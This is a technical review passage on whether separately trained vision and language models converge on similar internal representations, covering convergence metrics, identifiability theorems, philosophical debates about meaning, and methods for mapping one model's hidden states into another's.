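A score of 0.008 with ten neighbours means roughly one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level, because random picks from 15 million examples almost never coincide. But a score far above chance doesn't mean two representations are the same, because, as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

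Several other findings weaken the evidence for the trend. At a million examples, stronger language models agreed with DINOv2 only slightly more than weaker ones did. Among recent models, agreement levelled off even in the original setup. Agreement also fell when an image could have several valid captions, as images usually can outside curated datasets.

Vision and language models still agreed about broad regions. Their score stayed stable as the pool grew when the researchers always took the nearest 1% of the pool as neighbours. On coarse categories, the two kinds of model agreed almost as well as two models of the same kind. Within a category they arranged things differently, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap. Pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement as the pool grew, which is the study's most important finding for an exchange between language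 models.

Koepke and colleagues also offer an explanation that makes the result of Gröger and colleagues less impressive. With ten neighbours out of about a thousand, the "local" score is already coarse, since it measures only whether two models agree on the nearest 1%. In their view, the agreement that survived calibration and the agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap.

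### Why the tests disagree

An October 2026 paper tries to reconcile these results. In Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, each test becomes a criterion with all its details fixed: the relation it compares, the number of neighbours and examples, the choice of layers, any calibration, and how close a match it demands. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the stronger one also passes the weaker one. For exact agreement, the main ones run from weak to strong as follows:

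1. each input has the same k nearest neighbours in both models;
2. each input ranks all the other inputs by distance in the same order;
3. all the distances, between every pair of inputs, come in the same order;
4. all the distances are the same apart from overall scale;
5. all the distances are the same.

Shi and colleagues call their account the Lattice Representation Hypothesis because the criteria form a lattice, a partly ordered structure in which some pairs have no stronger member. The original argument for convergence describes idealised models that agree at level 5, but its evidence comes from level 1. Linear CKA depends on the distances up to overall scale, as at level 4, so two models can pass a neighbour test and fail a CKA test without contradiction.

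The ordering is strict only for exact agreement. Models that match approximately at level 4 can still fail to match at level 1, as in the earlier example of animals and vehicles.

The same reasoning applies to another challenge to the Aristotelian view, the report by You and others (2026) that agreement on minimum spanning trees grows with scale. A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs by the shortest possible total length of links, so it looks like a global structure. But Shi and colleagues prove that it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of vision and language models, such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared, so most of the apparent global agreement was nearest-neighbour agreement counted again.

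#### The calibrated trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether global convergence disappears under calibration. They compared 17 vision transformers with families of language models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA across all pairs of layers. A correlation of 1 means CKA always rises with size.

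| Family | Range of sizes | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Three of the four families lose most or all of the trend, in line with the calibrated result of Gröger and colleagues. It is unclear whether the calibration removed only chance agreement. The chance level of CKA rises with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its activations vary. When a researcher calibrates the maximum CKA over many layer pairs, the threshold is close to the chance level of the pair where chance agreement is highest. The best real match may be in a different pair with a much lower chance level.

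Suppose the best match for a small model is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.30. The calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.29. A larger model has a better match, 0.60, but also one layer with a very high chance level, which raises the threshold to 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.20, so the score falls with size even though the best match improves. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families. In Pythia, raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, and the upward trend remained after calibration.

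They then fixed the layer in advance, using either the middle of the network or the last layer. With the original preprocessing, the calibrated CKA trend had the same sign as the raw trend in every family. On that evidence, global convergence disappeared partly because of how the calibration handles the search through layers, and whether models converge globally remains an open question.

The trends are fragile in other ways, so this result doesn't re-establish the original hypothesis. The original study clipped unusually large values before comparing activations. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend in BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. So a routine preprocessing choice can reverse even the neighbour trend, which had held up in some form in every other retest. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also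 have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Size, width and depth all grow together within these two families, so the results can't show which of them is responsible for a trend.

#### The size of the pool

The collapse in larger pools has a simpler explanation, which is that adding texts makes the test much finer, even though the two models are exactly as similar as before. Suppose one model places texts at even intervals along a road a kilometre long, and a second model moves each text by up to two metres at random. With 100 texts, the gaps are ten metres, and a text's ten nearest neighbours, all within about 50 metres, hardly change. With 100,000 texts, the gaps are a centimetre and the ten nearest neighbours are within five centimetres, so after the random moves nearly all of them are replaced by other texts. Yet the nearest 10,000, which are again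 those within about 50 metres, are still mostly the same.

Shi and colleagues measured how quickly agreement falls as the test gets finer. They always counted ten neighbours but increased the pool from 256 to 16,384 images, drawn from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The rate of decline differed for other pairs. The table converts the median rates into the share of the score that would remain after a 64-fold increase in the pool.

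| Pair of models | Share of the neighbour score that remains |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models of one design with different random starting weights | 96% |
| Two vision models | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | 9% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | 1.6% |

The Pythia result shows that agreement does not always fall as the pool grows. The Pythia models, each with 410 million weights, were trained separately but share a design, and their agreement holds over the whole range of detail tested. Two vision models lose more than half of their agreement, which qualifies the finding by Koepke and colleagues that pairs of the same kind are stable.

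The rate of decline may also indicate whether an adapter can work. Shi and colleagues conjecture, without a complete proof, that the score stays level when one representation is a smooth distortion of the other, and that it falls towards zero when one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. If the conjecture is right, a level score is a good sign, because an adapter can in principle undo a smooth distortion. A falling score could mean that some distinctions the receiver needs are very faint in the sender's states, and an adapter that amplified them would also amplify the noise.

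The researchers also tested whether vision and language models order all distances the same way and merely stretch them differently, which would explain why neighbours match better than distances. For 136 pairs of models, they fitted a straight line relating the two sets of squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve instead. The curve typically explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch, or less. The models differ in which inputs they place closer together, so no rescaling of the distances would make them match.

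### Untrained models and the reasoning test

Most of this evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with each other. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Most of the analysis covers the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

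Usama and Chang also tested the same designs with random weights. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them diverge.

CKA's known biases make the size of that difference hard to interpret. With 800 inputs, the approximate chance formula from the previous section gives 0.72 for two unrelated models of width 2,048 and 0.84 for width 4,096. The true chance levels are probably lower, because real activations vary along fewer directions, but they could still account for a large part of both scores. Chance levels could also differ between the two groups. If random weights spread the activations over more directions than trained weights do, the untrained models would get a higher CKA for that reason alone.

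Bias does not explain why the untrained models score higher, however. Usama and Chang also computed the neighbour score with k = 5 and got 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones. Chance would give about 0.006 for both, whatever the width, so the untrained models do agree more about which problems are neighbours.

To explain why untrained networks agree so well, Usama and Chang point to features that all transformers share, such as the way each layer adds to the hidden state. The problems probably contribute too. Random weights give each token an arbitrary but fixed vector, so problems with many words in common tend to get similar states in any untrained network. The 800 problems also come from four benchmarks with different formats, and these differences may show up in the states of even a random network. Agreement of this kind is real but useless for an exchange, because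 the receiver could get the same information from the words.

The Platonic hypothesis is about how trained models compare as their ability increases, not about their starting point, so the result does not refute it.

Similarity could fall early in training, as the networks stop reflecting the bare wording, and rise again as they become more capable. The comparison does undermine the common assumption that a high score between two trained models proves they have learned the same things. The comparison also needs careful interpretation, because trained models score much higher in the paper's other analyses, for example with a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers.

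In the reasoning test, Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most solved. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the first group, at 0.645 against 0.584, and two models with 70 and 72 billion weights showed a similar gap in CKA. One might expect the opposite pattern if convergence came from a shared grasp of reality.

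With only about 200 inputs in each group, the chance formula gives roughly 0.9 even at width 2,048, so the CKA values are weak evidence by themselves, and the neighbour scores are better. The pattern is clear in science and in the questions about misconceptions, negligible in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

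They also report that models' representations are similar while the models take in a problem but diverge while they work out the answer. They divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If this holds up, a sender's earlier layers would be easier to translate than its later ones, which hold more of its conclusions. But 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they report for deep layers in another analysis, so it may depend heavily on where they divided the networks.

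Finally, a classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its states predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Models may therefore share information that they hardly use but that a similarity score still counts.

### What an exchange can rely on

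It is well established that vision models and language models agree on coarse distinctions. Both usually place a street scene among other street scenes, even in pools of millions. Direct measurements suggest that they don't agree on fine distinctions. An exchange between them could plausibly convey what kind of thing an image shows, but the sender's similarity structure is unlikely to pick out one particular car among thousands.

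Two language models have an advantage because they can read identical text. Across the 14 models that Usama and Chang compared, a problem's five nearest neighbours in one model included, on average, a little over two of its five nearest neighbours in another, though results from untrained models show that some of this overlap may come from wording. The best evidence for agreement in fine detail comes from the small Pythia models, which have the same design. It is reasonable to expect two language models from different companies to agree on topics and broad meaning, but their agreement on finer distinctions would need to be measured for each pair.

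Such a measurement is informative only if the texts in the test pool are as similar to one another as those in the intended use. If the messages must distinguish one version of a contract from another, the pool should contain many versions of the same contract. A thousand unrelated texts would give a high score whether or not the models agree on the details that matter. The designer should also fix the layers and preprocessing before measuring, since either choice can reverse a trend.

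It is also risky to postpone an exchange of internal states in the hope that larger models will make it easy. The rise in agreement between vision and language models levelled off with recent models, and the trends within model families depend on the method used. Whether language models that nobody has compared are likely to agree in fine detail depends on what causes such agreement.

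## Why separate training might lead to the same representation

Two networks could in principle perform the same task in unrelated ways, so any agreement between them needs an explanation. A theorem partly explains agreement in the final layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models make exactly the same predictions and a few other conditions hold, a single invertible matrix converts the final hidden states of one into those of the other. The two models then differ only in the way networks A and C did in the first section.

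### Identical predictions

The theorem covers models that score each possible output y for an input x with a dot product. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The final hidden state f(x) has M numbers, and the model stores a vector g(y) of the same length for each output. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, Z(x):

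p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x).

A second model has its own functions f′ and g′. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Both models have this form, the same list of outputs and final states of M numbers.
- For every input that the data can contain, they give every output the same probability.
- The outputs are varied enough. There must be M + 1 outputs, y₀ to y_M, for which none of the M differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) is a weighted sum of the others, and the same must hold for g′. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition.

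The proof takes five steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the formula: log p(y|x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x).
2. Subtract the equation for y₀ from the equation for yᵢ. Z(x) is the same for every output, so it cancels: log p(yᵢ|x) − log p(y₀|x) = (g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))·f(x).
3. The left side is equal in the two models, so the right sides are equal too: (g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
4. Write this equation for each i from 1 to M. Make the differences for g the columns of a matrix L and those for g′ the columns of L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
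5. By the diversity condition, L and L′ are invertible. Therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), or f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so it converts the states for all inputs.

Suppose two models each have three outputs and states of two numbers, and use powers of 2 instead of e. The first model stores the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second stores (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both give the outputs probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The first output's score is 0 because its vector is (0, 0). The second output is twice as likely as the first and the third is four times as likely, so their scores must be 1 and 2. The first model's state is therefore (1, 2). In the second model, the state's two numbers must add up to 1, and the first minus the second must be 2, so the state is (1.5, −0.5). The matrix A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] turns (1.5, −0.5) into (1, 2).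 The same matrix would convert the second model's state into the first's for any other probabilities on which the models agreed.

The theorem places no restriction on the network that computes f, so the two models may have different designs and numbers of layers. Language models also have plenty of outputs relative to the size of their states. Qwen3-4B, for instance, has 151,669 tokens and states of 2,560 numbers. But the proof also shows that M log ratios determine the final state completely, so a model that sends this state to another is in effect sending only its next-token probabilities in a compact form.

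Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on the four released sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They compared the models' layers using SVCCA and found the last layers much more alike than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the models differ in width and so don't strictly meet its conditions. The models also share a tokenizer and a developer.

### Nearly identical predictions

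No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions, so we need to know whether nearly equal predictions are enough for their representations to match. The usual training loss for language models corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and p′ and one input x, this is the sum over outputs y of p(y|x) · log(p(y|x) / p′(y|x)). In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like even when no linear map comes close to matching their final states.

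Their construction is easiest to picture when each state is two numbers. The first model's output vectors are spokes of equal length around a circle, one for each label, and its state for a picture points closest to the spoke for the correct label. The second model has the same spokes with the labels in a different order, and each cluster of states has moved with its label. Both models choose the same label for every picture. As the spokes get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to that label, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. But the clusters remain in different orders, and for some orders no matrix converts one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

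The KL divergence barely reflects the difference because it gives unlikely outputs almost no weight. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, one model gives "truck" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion. This adds only about 0.000014 to the divergence, but the logarithms differ by about 14, and the proof recovers the state from logarithms. After most texts, only a few next tokens are plausible, so language models can differ in this way on many tokens.

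Ordinary training can also produce models that perform equally well but have different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using two numbers to represent each image. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions were not nearly equal, however, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Representing ten classes in two dimensions also makes their order matter more than it might in a wide network.

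Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between predictions, the log-likelihood variance distance, that does guarantee similar states. They divide each output's log probability by the spread, across inputs, of the log ratio of its probability to a reference output's. Then they measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs, and take the largest result over all outputs. They repeat this with inputs and outputs swapped, and add small terms that compare the spreads. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For M = 2,560, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002, and even the small CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply.

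A follow-up paper, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. For each input, they shift each model's scores to average zero, then take the root-mean-square difference d between the two sets. They prove that mean CCA is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where μ is the variance of the scores along the weakest of the M directions they use. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small d if no probability falls below some τ, but only through the inequality

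d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL.

With 151,669 tokens, τ can be at most 1/151,669, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 86 million.

The same paper shows the practical effect in distillation, where developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, students that minimised the KL divergence reached 48.0% accuracy and a mean CCA with the teacher of 0.52. Students that minimised the squared logit distance reached 49.3% accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.76. On pictures of birds, students trained with KL named the species well, but simple classifiers trained to predict attributes such as crest colour from the students' states barely beat chance. A model that learned from another's outputs may therefore still have incompatible states, which could matter for families like Qwen3, though all of these students were small image models.

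### Earlier layers and real training

Models can exchange states from layers other than the final one, but the original theorem covers only the final layer. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to intermediate layers. If the part of a network after a middle layer preserved all distances between states, the middle states would be the same distances apart as the outputs. Two models with the same outputs would then have middle states that matched after a rotation, reflection or shift.

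Real layers do change distances. Suppose the later part stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Nelson and colleagues prove that the mismatch left after the best rigid transformation is then at most

c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. With no distortion, the bound is zero. A distortion of 1% already gives 0.14cΔ, and 10% gives 0.46cΔ.

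This is a closer match than the original theorem guarantees, since a rotation is a special kind of linear map. But it requires a condition that language models probably violate. Many different texts lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities, so the later layers must bring together states that started far apart. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, and point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

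They also suggest removing the remaining rotation with independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which a model's values are as statistically independent as possible. A researcher can apply it to each model separately, and if it succeeds, only the order and signs of the coordinates remain to be matched. Sweeney found the same freedom of order and sign within a single RMSNorm transformer.

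Both theorems describe models that have reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such theory ignores the starting weights and the course of training, and that no one has conclusively explained when and why representations converge. Experiments on small networks are more encouraging. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained networks 16 to 256 units wide on artificial data and found that the wider ones were more similar to one another, both in their representations and, by the stricter distance, in their predictions. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that linear similarity increased with more data and more hidden units. Both studies compared networks trained on the same kind of data, so they can't show how size affects similarity when the data differ.

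### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues make a looser argument that covers whole networks and different training objectives. They propose that three pressures drive large models towards one representation. The same objection applies to all three, because models trained on different data or types of input receive different information.

The first pressure is the number of tasks. Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain as tasks are added. Predicting the next token of varied text amounts to a great many tasks at once. The identifiability proof makes this idea exact, since each log ratio on which two models agree adds an equation about the state, and M such equations leave only the matrix A free. But models trained on different data perform different tasks. A vision model never has to distinguish an argument for free speech from an argument against it, so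 its training doesn't determine how it would represent them. Huh and colleagues concede that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may share little.

Greater capacity can also lead networks to the same representation. Two small networks may be unable to express the best representation and may learn different approximations of it, while two large ones can both learn it. This assumes that the same representation is best for both. If their training data differ, the best representations may differ too, and extra capacity would then bring each network closer to its own best representation.

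A network with more capacity could also fit its data in needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues use a bias towards simplicity to explain why this doesn't make representations differ more. They note that deep networks tend to find simple fits even without a penalty for complexity, and hypothesise that this tendency grows with size. But the simplest fit to one dataset may not be the simplest fit to another, and a narrow task may have a shortcut that is simpler than any accurate model of the world. What counts as simple also depends on the network's design, so two transformers may have similar representations partly because they are both transformers. Huh and colleagues also mention that developers' shared preferences and hardware may be making models more alike.

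For exchanging internal states, similarity that comes from a shared design is as useful as similarity that comes from learning about the same world, provided that it extends to the information in the message and lasts into the next generation of models. The objection about different information is weaker for two language models, which probably learned from much of the same public text. It still applies fully to anything only one of them has read, such as a private archive or text in a rare language. Unfortunately, a sender is most useful when it knows something the receiver doesn't, and in that case all three pressures give the least reason to expect their representations to match.

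### Learning what occurs together

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus about what models are converging on, if they are converging. Huh and colleagues propose one candidate, a table of how often things occur together, and show that certain learners would arrive at it in an idealised world.

That world is a sequence of separate events. A camera or a writer records each event, and different events always produce different records. A contrastive learner is a model that receives pairs of records and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together from pairs that someone drew at random. It scores each pair by the dot product of the two representations. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. By the rules of probability, this equals a constant plus the pointwise mutual information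 (PMI) of the two records:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

Here P(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and b as a genuine pair, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of drawing each one separately.

Suppose rain and an umbrella each have a probability of 0.1, and their joint probability is 0.05. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.01, so the ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. In the idealised world, pictures of the two events occur together exactly as often as the words for them do. The best image learner and the best text learner therefore get the same dot products, up to a constant that disappears when we centre the data. Their CKA would be 1, and a rotation or reflection would convert the states of one into those of the other.

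Huh and colleagues tried this on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 pictures, calculated PMI values from the counts, and used them to place the colours in three dimensions. They also placed 20 colour words in three dimensions, using the distances between the words in two language models, one contrastive and one that predicts missing words. All three layouts roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. However, they compared the layouts mostly by eye, and colour is a favourable case because pictures show it directly and people often write about it.

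The argument fails when different events produce the same record. Suppose two cars are equally common, but one appears near a beach five times as often as chance would predict and the other only as often as chance would predict. A vision model that can distinguish them should learn PMI values of log 5 and 0. If every caption calls both "a red car", a text model can learn only the average ratio of 3, which gives a PMI of log 3 for both. No adapter can recover the difference from the text model's states. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and for these they make only the weaker claim that shared information limits alignment.

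The proof also concerns contrastive learners, whereas most large language models predict the next token. It implies that all distances between items should match across models, but the evidence reviewed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) suggests that items have the same neighbours across models without having the same distances.

### Does matching geometry mean matching content?

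Even if two models arrange their states in the same way, those states may not be about the same things. Philosophers debated a version of this problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland held that a concept's meaning is its position in a space of neural activations, relative to other concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that people and networks differ in their wiring, so their spaces have no common dimensions for comparing positions. They also raised what they called the collateral information problem, which concerns people with different histories. A vet and a child both mean dogs when they say "dog", but the vet also connects dogs with rabies and vaccines. If meaning is position, the two seem to mean different things.

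Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell answered the objection about wiring by comparing distances within each network, much as RSA does, so they needed no common dimensions. They found similar states in networks that had learned the same categories from differently coded inputs and with different numbers of hidden units. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* describes how Churchland then adopted their technique. Positions can therefore be compared, but the problem of collateral information remains, because the vet's extra knowledge would change the distances too.

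The same dispute has returned with the Platonic hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a common reality can't explain why the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", because dragons don't exist. A defender could reply that stories about dragons are real events and that models learn which words occur together in them, but that would mean the models are converging on how people talk.

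*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper that draws on Wittgenstein's later work, takes roughly that position. It argues that the mathematics of the hypothesis involves only relations between representations, and that the Platonic reality is an optional addition. On this reading, the shared geometry reflects human practice at a particular time. Because that practice changes, models trained on text from different periods would have somewhat different targets. Huh and colleagues' account is compatible with this reading, since it allows an "event" to be just a label that links observations, with no physical meaning.

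Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an older argument of Fodor's, the disjunction problem. Suppose a state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't establish that the state means "dog" and that the horse is an error, because the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light". Comparing two models doesn't help, since both may have the same state in the same situations. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment shows only that models develop similar useful structures. They also cite the calibration work of Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of the problem, but the two are only loosely related. The calibration work concerns chance similarity, which shrinks with more inputs, while the disjunction problem would remain even if two models matched perfectly.

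Some researchers favour theories in which what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it.

An exchange can succeed without settling this dispute. A model that arranges musical notes by pitch and one that arranges cities by latitude might have the same geometry, but an engineer wouldn't pair notes with cities. The engineer gives both models the same texts, which determines which states should correspond. The receiver then only has to process the converted state as it would its own state for that text. An exchange can also fail when both models represent dogs by any philosopher's standard, if they do so in forms that no adapter can convert. Of the criteria in this dispute, Landau and Keren's emphasis on later use is the closest to something an engineer can test, because the engineer can observe what the receiver does with the converted state.

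## Fitting a map from one model's states to another's

The simplest adapter is a matrix fitted to pairs of states that the two models produce for the same texts. The theorem in the previous section guarantees such a matrix only for the final hidden states of models with identical predictions. For other layers and real models, one has to fit a matrix and test how well it maps the states. The choice of fitting method depends on how many pairs are available, and some methods need none.

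### Fitting to paired states

Let X hold the sender's states and Y the receiver's, with one row per input and both matrices centred. Least squares picks the matrix B that makes ‖XB − Y‖² as small as possible. If XᵀX is invertible, the answer is

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

To convert a new state, we subtract the sender's average, multiply by B and add the receiver's average. This conversion is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant.

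Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It starts from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ. To see why, expand the error:

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·trace(RᵀXᵀY).

Only the last term depends on R, so we want the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, to be as large as possible. When we substitute the decomposition, the trace becomes trace(ZS), where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

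Suppose the sender's states for four inputs are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the receiver's are (0, 2), (0, −2), (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The receiver's states are the sender's rotated by a quarter turn, with one direction stretched threefold. Then XᵀY = [[0, 8], [−6, 0]], which decomposes into U = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], S = [[8, 0], [0, 6]] and Vᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. The best rotation, UVᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], is the quarter turn. It correctly sends (2, 0) to (0, 2), but it sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0) instead of (−3, 0). For least squares, XᵀX = [[8, 0], [0, 2]], so B = [[0, 1], [−3, 0]], which reproduces all four of the receiver's states exactly.

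Least squares always fits the given pairs at least as well as Procrustes, because it minimizes the error over all matrices, including rotations. It can still do worse on new inputs, because it may amplify noise in coordinates that barely vary in the sender. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty, λ‖B‖², for large entries in the matrix B. A rotation never amplifies errors, but it can also overfit. In a very high-dimensional space, a few random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so a rotation can map one such set almost exactly onto another with similar lengths. Both methods therefore need to be tested on pairs that were not used for fitting.

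The fitting method needs a small change when the models have different widths, because no true rotation connects spaces of different dimensions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, keep only as many singular directions as both models can supply. Their map discards the part of the sender's vector outside those directions and rotates the rest. They write states as columns, so they decompose YᵀX instead of XᵀY.

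Murphy and Brostow avoid mismatched tokens by using only words that are a single token in all five tokenizers they study. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met this requirement and passed a few other filters, such as a minimum length.

### A few shared inputs as landmarks

A full matrix between two models of width 2,560 has about 6.6 million entries, and fitting it well takes many pairs. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoid fitting altogether. They choose a few hundred inputs, called anchors, and run each model on them. They then describe any other input by its similarity to each anchor in turn:

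r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Here x and the a's stand for one model's states for those inputs. The list r(x) is the relative representation.

Suppose the first model's anchors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its state for some input is (0.8, 0.6). The state's cosines with the two anchors are 0.8 and 0.96. A second model, rotated by 90 degrees and twice as large, has its anchors at (0, 2) and (−1.6, 1.2) and its state at (−1.2, 1.6). Its cosines are also 0.8 and 0.96, so the states can be matched without computing the rotation. Cosines are unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall scale. They change when all the states shift by a constant, so the states need centring. They also change when the states are stretched along one axis, a limitation the method shares with Procrustes.

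The method matched individual words well. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words from FastText and Word2Vec, two older collections of word vectors with different training data, and used 300 random words as anchors. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the raw coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones. The nearest relative vector in the other collection nearly always belonged to the same word, but only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both collections.

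The researchers then trained classifiers on the relative representations from one frozen text model and applied them to the relative representations from another. The models were ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT, all transformers that turn text into states but don't generate text. The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Same model, relative | Other model, relative | Other model, raw coordinates |
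|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Positive or negative review | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Exact rating of a review | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |

Most of the ability remained after the swap, but scores fell by 12 to 17 points on every task. The losses were also uneven. Scores for encyclopedia topics had a standard deviation of 21 points.

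With images, the loss was larger when the classes were finer. When the image model changed, scores fell from 80–92 to 53–85 for 20 broad classes, and from 73–82 to 31–62 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. This fits the finding that models agree better on broad categories than within them, though the two tests also used different pictures. The biggest losses occurred with classifiers trained on the one model that had more dimensions than there were anchors. In such a model, some differences between states lie at right angles to every anchor, so they barely change the cosines.

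A more basic drawback of relative representations is that a language model that is already trained can't use them directly. Moschella and colleagues trained each classifier to take lists of cosines as input, whereas an already trained receiver takes hidden states in its own coordinates. Someone would have to retrain part of the receiver or convert the cosines back into a hidden state.

### Translating without any pairs

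Someone who has stolen a database of vectors may have neither the texts nor the model that produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that translation can still work in this case. Its method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole passage. The models that produce them are trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. Search engines use these vectors to find relevant documents.

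The researchers trained vec2vec on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage embedded by both. The translator consists of three kinds of small neural networks. Each model has an input adapter, which maps its embeddings into a common space, and an output adapter, which maps vectors from that space back to the model's own coordinates. Between the adapters is a backbone that both models share. A vector translated from model 1 to model 2 goes through model 1's input adapter, the backbone and model 2's output adapter.

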